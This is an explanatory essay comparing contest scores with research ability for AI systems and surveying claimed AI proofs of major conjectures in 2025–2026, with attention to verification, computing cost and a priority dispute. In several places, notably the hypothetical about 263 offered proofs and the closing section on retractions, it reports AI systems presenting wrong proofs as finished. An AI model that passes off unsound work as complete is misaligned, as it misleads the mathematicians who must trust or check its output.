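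If the claims are right, Burnham's complaint about 2025 no longer applies in its original form, because the systems have solved whatever hard problems the contest contained. Someone still has to read the proofs to answer his other question, whether the systems needed a creative idea or only laborious work. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024 by a long case analysis unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. The step from five problems to six is also weak evidence of progress on its own, because a system that solves 83% of problems would get all six right about one time in three (0.83⁶).

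### What IMO scores predict for people

For people, contest scores predict success in research. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO from 1981 to 2000 and counted their doctorates, publications, citations and major honours in mathematics up to 2015. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2% won a Fields Medal.

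A study of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) contestants compared those from the same country and year. Each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A complete solution is worth seven points, which corresponds to roughly 20% more publications. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from top-ten mathematics departments, although only about nine people in the sample (0.2%) won one. A later study by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang also concludes that olympiads, and the IMO in particular, can identify future innovators early.

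Points on the harder problems predicted more about contestants' research than points on the easier ones. That fits the coverage account, since well-trained contestants are more likely to have templates for the easier problems. We would also see this result if harder problems were better at separating the best contestants from the excellent ones.

Part of the link between contest scores and later research comes from factors other than ability, and these don't apply to an AI model. A contestant who goes into finance publishes no mathematics, so the figures partly measure who chose to become a mathematician. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether a high score itself helps, by raising someone's confidence or getting them into a better university.

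Contestants from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. Worse universities and less money for research could explain much of this gap. But Agarwal and Gaule also mention the possibility that some contestants train more intensively for the IMO, so that the same score reflects less mathematical ability. They don't establish this, and they point out that training is presumably better in richer countries. If intensive training does affect people's scores this way, it could have a much larger effect on machines' scores.

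### Why the link may not hold for machines

A contestant has a few years to practise and an ordinary memory, which limits how much of a contest her templates can cover. Her score therefore says something about what she can do without them. Even if she solves every covered problem, the share of the others she solves must satisfy

$$b\ \ge\ \frac{S-c}{1-c}.$$

Suppose that human limits keep people to templates for at most 40% of a contest's problems (an invented figure). Someone who scores 83% must then solve at least (0.83 − 0.40)/0.60 = 72% of the problems for which she has no template. A system with templates for 90% of the problems could get the same score without solving any of the others. IMO scores can predict research performance well among people because people share roughly the same limits, but the prediction may fail for a solver that doesn't share them.

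Contest scores also reflect traits that people later bring to research. Jacob Tsimerman won IMO gold medals in 2003 and 2004 and a Fields Medal in 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Jacob Tsimerman Wins 2026 Fields Medal for Andre Oort Conjecture Proof* (2026), he credits competitions with teaching him to keep working on a problem for hours even when he was almost certainly stuck. As a teenager, he practised olympiad problems for five hours a day after school. A high score is a sign of this persistence in a person, whereas how long a model keeps working depends largely on how much computing its operators pay for.

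The order of difficulty also differs between people and models. Problem 1 was the easiest of the 2025 problems for people. One national team scored 39 of the 42 available points on it, though its best member finished 91st. No publicly available model solved it in the tests that Burnham describes, apparently because models lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle. When the order of difficulty differs, a medal threshold based on human scores has no fixed meaning when applied to a model.

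A model could also do better in research than we would expect of a person with the same contest score, at least where the needed method is already in print. Models have read far more of the research literature than any contestant, so their templates may cover more of research than the 30% assumed for X. At 70% coverage, X would score 69%. Burnham noticed that models recognised a link between problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO and Gabriel graphs, a topic that the organisers probably didn't expect any contestant to know. The link wasn't enough to solve the problem, but spotting obscure connections is often useful in research.

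### What a contest leaves out

Research differs from a contest in ways that affect every solver. In a July 2025 comment reproduced in Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. He thought long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data were obstacles for AI systems, though he allowed that some of these might soon be solved or already had been. AI systems have since solved open problems, so his list describes the obstacles as of mid-2025.

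Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying in 2025 that when he arrived at Cambridge with his IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds. Buzzard presumably lacked mostly years of advanced study, which he went on to do, and he became a research mathematician, as his medal would have predicted. A model has already processed much of that material in training, so its difficulty is more likely to be in using it. Riehl found in 2025 that chatbots tended to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model she asked assumed that a fact about ordinary categories also holds for a certain infinite-dimensional kind, the same kind of error a solver makes by applying a familiar result without checking its conditions.

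Contestants know that each problem has a short solution, which also lets them rule out many approaches before they start. An open question may have no short solution, or the statement to be proved may be false. Suppose a system receives 1,000 open questions, of which only 100 have a proof within its reach. It proves 83 of those and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 20% of the other 900. It then offers 263 proofs, of which 83, or 32%, are correct. The same system would score 83% in a contest with only problems like those 100. Contest scores don't measure the 20% error rate, which would matter a great deal to a mathematician who has to check all 263 proofs.

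Agarwal and Gaule list some of the same differences and add that research involves forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems. Like contests, most research-level tests don't assess this. First Proof, for example, gave AI models ready-made problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10.

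## What the research results of 2025 and 2026 show

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so success on open problems should rule out recall of a specific solution, as long as the problems are in fact open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced solutions to several supposedly open problems that had already been solved.

### Erdős problems with published solutions

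The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems Paul Erdős posed. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved ones and made progress on another eleven. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

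The model had done a literature search rather than solved anything. Tao considers such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The episode also shows that the label "open" is more reliable for some problems than for others. Specialists who have worked on a famous problem for decades would almost certainly know if someone had solved it, while perhaps only one person has looked into a given problem on a long list.

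A month earlier, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had described using GPT-5 to get past an obstacle in a proof after several rounds of correction. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". Aaronson has since written about many of the results, and his views have changed a great deal.

### Research questions with hidden answers

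The First Proof challenge uses questions that mathematicians have answered but not published. For its first set, in February 2026, a group of mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until AI developers had had time to attempt the questions. A model can't recall or look up a proof that has never been public, but the organisers know that each question has one.

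Castelvecchi reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10. This is respectable but imprecise, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even when the answers are hidden, a model may have learned the techniques of the mathematician who posed the question, since she has usually published related work.

### The unit-distance counterexample

Suppose you place $n$ points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing gives $n-1$ pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives more, about

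$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. However small $\delta$ is, a fixed exponent eventually beats one that shrinks to zero. A commenter in a forum thread by tedsanders, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, quotes OpenAI's statement of the result, which adds that the original proof gives no value for $\delta$.

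Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture for decades, so the model had no solution to recall, and most of its training data on the subject would have pointed towards the wrong answer. The disproof is therefore harder to explain by approximate retrieval than a proof of something everyone expected.

People reportedly adapted the technique within about a week. If so, they understood it well enough to reuse it, which makes it a method by Pólya's joke that a method is a device you have used twice. The quick adaptation also suggests that specialists already knew its components, even if nobody had combined them for this problem.

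### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of the official problem's four statements is enough. According to statements A and B, flows stay smooth, while according to C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

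OpenAI announced proofs of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An internal system had found a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, although its total energy stays finite.

Nobody had published a solution, but an important part of the method was already in print. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a flow with a singularity. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But the prize problem requires a smooth force, and the force in their solution wasn't smooth.

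A simpler sum shows how smooth layers can add up to something that isn't smooth. Each term of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sin(4^k x)}{2^k}$$

is perfectly smooth, and the sum is continuous. But differentiating multiplies term $k$ by $4^k$, so the terms grow like $2^k$ instead of shrinking, and the sum turns out not to have a derivative anywhere. Dividing by $k!$ instead of $2^k$ cures this. After $m$ derivatives, term $k$ is at most $4^{mk}/k!$, and these bounds add up to less than $e^{4^m}$, which is finite for every $m$.

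The fluid problem can't be fixed so easily, because the speeds have to become infinite while the force stays smooth. OpenAI describes the difficulty as making very large terms in the equations cancel precisely. Quanta Magazine identifies keeping the force smooth as the step where the AI-assisted work appears to have succeeded. On the middle view, succeeding there means adapting a template that didn't quite fit, which experts had been unable to do for this problem.

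Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the model could have used their papers without having memorized them.

People also made some of the choices. OpenAI assigned the four statements to separate groups of agents and gave other agents easier problems. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents resolved the Euler question for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started.

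### The dispute over unpublished work

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations for about a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who took part in a personal capacity. They built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and used Codex and Anthropic's Claude. On 15 August, they obtained a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. By 22 August, they had checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

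Buckmaster's complaint raises the recall question again, this time about a year of unpublished research rather than a contest problem. He says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which he describes asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds his claim that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen forced blowup as their route, and that he knew of nobody else working on it.

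OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly and recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher Buckmaster names, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The allegations are about people's conduct, so settling them wouldn't show where the model got its ideas.

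If the model trained on the drafts, they would have given it a technique and a good sign that it worked, but not a finished proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, but for Navier–Stokes they had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version. A leak would still reduce the credit due to the model, because the middle view counts choosing an approach as a large part of skill.

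The similarity of the two approaches is weak evidence of a leak, because both drew on the same published papers and the forced version of the problem had been on the official list since 2000. Shared details found in the drafts but in none of the published papers would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI holds most of the other evidence that could decide the matter. An independent examiner could search the new model's training data for the drafts, including reworded copies, and check the logs of what the agents read. A leak is possible because OpenAI says it had been training the model since 28 August, almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough. The most direct test would be to give the same prompts to a model that had finished training before 15 August. If that model found the proof, the drafts weren't necessary, but if it failed, the new model might have used leaked drafts or might simply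 be stronger.

OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts. The prompts could show whether its researchers steered the agents towards a particular method, but not what the model had learned in training.

OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted the effort. It heard on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour was wrong about what the pair had solved, but it still gave OpenAI some of the advantage that contestants have in knowing that a solution exists.

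### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results among them and notes that only some came with Lean proofs. As of the next day, apparently nobody had understood more than a few of the proofs, if any.

One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Researchers in this area often encode a message with a lot of redundancy, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. One standard choice, the long code, records the value that every possible yes-or-no function takes on the message, so a message with ten possible values needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof of the conjecture for much of her career, wrote that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely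 new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than the long code or its known shorter relative.

Her judgement is perhaps the clearest claim by any specialist that these results contain a new idea, but it was a first reaction, sent in text messages on the night of the release. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, complained that many of its citations were irrelevant, and still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

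Henry Yuen found more that was familiar in another OpenAI proof. If two players who can't communicate can win a game against a referee at most 90% of the time, their chance of winning 50 separate rounds is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the referee asks all 50 questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across rounds, so their chance may fall more slowly as the number of rounds grows. In 2016, Yuen proved a weaker rate of decline for players who share quantum entanglement, and left open whether the decline is exponential.

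Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his own paper stopped. It gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion", to specialists in two neighbouring fields. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it had made little progress. He presumed the new proof was correct but hadn't yet digested it. By his account, the model combined known tools that no single person had brought to the problem, which is what Boden called combinational creativity.

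### Exponential time and Kakeya

On 26 October, OpenAI announced another group of results. One contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas whose conditions each involve three yes-or-no variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Roughly, the hypothesis is that for some fixed $\delta>0$, no algorithm can always finish in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps.

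For $n=100$ and $\delta=0.3$, that bound would be $2^{30}$, or about a billion steps. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would need only $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. These rates are only illustrations. OpenAI says its algorithm is subexponential, which means that for every fixed $\delta$ it would take fewer steps than $2^{\delta n}$ once $n$ is large enough. OpenAI says the algorithm can also count the satisfying assignments. As with the unit-distance problem, most specialists had expected the opposite answer.

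Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. A Czech report, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, notes that the Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's, but that this bound still refutes the hypothesis. By 21 November, a blogger with a doctorate in physics was outlining the argument for general readers in Siggy (2026), *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, so people had evidently begun to absorb the method within a month.

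The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a region can be if it contains thin tubes pointing in every direction. In 2025, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case, which one mathematician described in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) as a once-in-a-century kind of result. OpenAI now claims to have proved a conjecture about waves, which would settle both the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and another well-known conjecture. Wang and Zahl's proof was public long before this claim, so OpenAI's model may have built on their techniques. Only a close reading can show how much of the new argument extends theirs.

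### Old ideas in new proofs

On 20 November, Alpöge released what he says is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

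This is close to the skill that the middle view describes, but Alpöge and Claude share it. Alpöge had a method with an unmet condition and found a way round it, while Claude did much of the work that made the new version succeed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises remarks by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

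Another November result also combines old and new ideas. An AI system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on problems without special structure. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its key step is a new inequality.

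On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, tentatively reads both proofs as beginning with a highly nontrivial compression and ending with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses the research programme that mathematicians had developed specifically for this kind of question.

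The best sign that AI has found a new technique would be further results that depend on it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that several of the latest proofs share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices. If specialists confirm this, AI systems have found something closer to a general technique than a one-off trick. People can also build on AI-generated ideas. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to AI and said their own work was verifying and simplifying the argument.

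These judgements don't fit cleanly into "new" or "old", partly because novelty depends on what the solver already knows. Even the strongest claims of novelty are about a code, an inequality or a framework within a longer argument that also uses known mathematics. Most human proofs mix new and known ideas in the same way.

### What the checks establish

A correct Lean proof can fail to prove the intended theorem if its formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Someone also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. For the Riemann Hypothesis, these checks took about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent proof checkers and certified both the statement and the proof.

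The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft guide to the argument that still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove in conventional form. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the Exponential Time and VP ≠ VNP results as claims.

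| Result | Machine check | Human review, with date of latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's Lean proof | Further scrutiny still to come (September) |
| Unique Games | Lean proof | Nobody yet understood it (7 October) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound | Aaronson treats the hypothesis as refuted (24 November); Eurasia Review calls this a claim (3 December) |
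| Kakeya in all dimensions | None reported | OpenAI had released the proof for specialists to examine (October) |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Lean proof | Not yet peer reviewed (November) |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Nobody fully understands the proof (2 December) |
| VP ≠ VNP | Both proofs in Lean; three external checkers accepted Anthropic's | No public record of a full human review (late November) |

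Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a machine-checked Lean certificate had so far needed retracting, whereas several without one had.

### Selection and computing power

We can't estimate how often a system succeeds without knowing how often it fails. If OpenAI's 372 October results came from 500 attempts, the success rate would be 74%. If they came from 10,000, it would be under 4%. Later that month, the company's mathematical advisory panel recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The panel seems to have had this uncertainty in mind.

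OpenAI disclosed more about its work on Navier–Stokes. It said it had tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. By its account, this took about 300 billion output tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. But it didn't see every attempt through, because it moved agents off the other problems once the Euler result looked promising, so one success among six Millennium problems is a poor estimate of what the system would have achieved with equal effort on each.

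Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours. The agents didn't all run throughout, so the true figure is lower. OpenAI said at a press conference that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* With that much computing power, even very unreliable attempts can succeed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a proof, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time, and Lean could identify it.

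Even so, the system is unlikely to have succeeded by blind search. The earlier example of a proof built from 30 techniques had 24.3 million possible five-step sequences, which ten thousand agents could cover in 2,430 attempts each. With ten steps, each agent would have to try about 186,000 sequences a second to finish in 88 hours. The real proof was surely far longer than ten steps, so the agents must have chosen steps well enough to avoid nearly all the dead ends.

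The cost hardly matters for predicting which problems an AI company can solve next year, if the company is willing to pay it. It matters more for comparing a model's skill with a mathematician's, or for predicting what a model will do on an ordinary budget.

Selection also affects the choice between the two imaginary systems, X and Y. A list of solved problems doesn't show whether known techniques covered them. If they did, X could have solved most of them too. We would need to know whether the failures cluster among problems that need a new technique.

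### Which predictions failed

Davis and Marcus's "pure fantasy" remark about world-class AI mathematicians looks worse after the Navier–Stokes proof, which came about fourteen months after the 2025 IMO. The forecast they mocked was perhaps slightly early, but it wasn't fantasy. Litt had allowed that the obstacles he listed in July 2025 might not hold AI systems back for long, and they didn't. Aaronson's judgement about research papers, which described September 2025 and wasn't a forecast, was out of date within a year.

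The results are also hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's revised account, which implies that models will fail on problems much larger than those they trained on. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut it to about 76,000 lines, so much of the original was padding, but the shorter version is still a very long argument. Kambhampati could answer that Alpöge guided the model and Lean caught its mistakes. But guidance can explain less of the October release, where most results reportedly came from a single prompt.

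The results fit Tao's scepticism better, though no amount of success could have counted against it. "General cleverness" with strict checking fairly describes agents that produce huge numbers of attempts and use Lean to verify those they haven't discarded.

Davis and Marcus's complaint about false proofs also still applies where there is no formal check. The retractions Aaronson mentions show that AI systems still present some wrong proofs as finished. Lean makes this much less harmful in pure mathematics, at least when people have checked the formal statement, but it doesn't make the model any better at detecting its own failures.

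Sceptics can also point out that people chose nearly all these problems. Mathematicians had stated them precisely, some more than a century ago, and had agreed that they were important. Proving a known conjecture is only part of research, and these results are little evidence of whether a model can judge which new questions are worth asking.

The proofs are also hard to learn from. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. According to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026), twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter in September criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding. Bad writing isn't evidence of recall, since a solver can explain an excellent idea terribly. But until someone works through a proof and separates its ideas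 from its padding, specialists can only guess how much of it is new.
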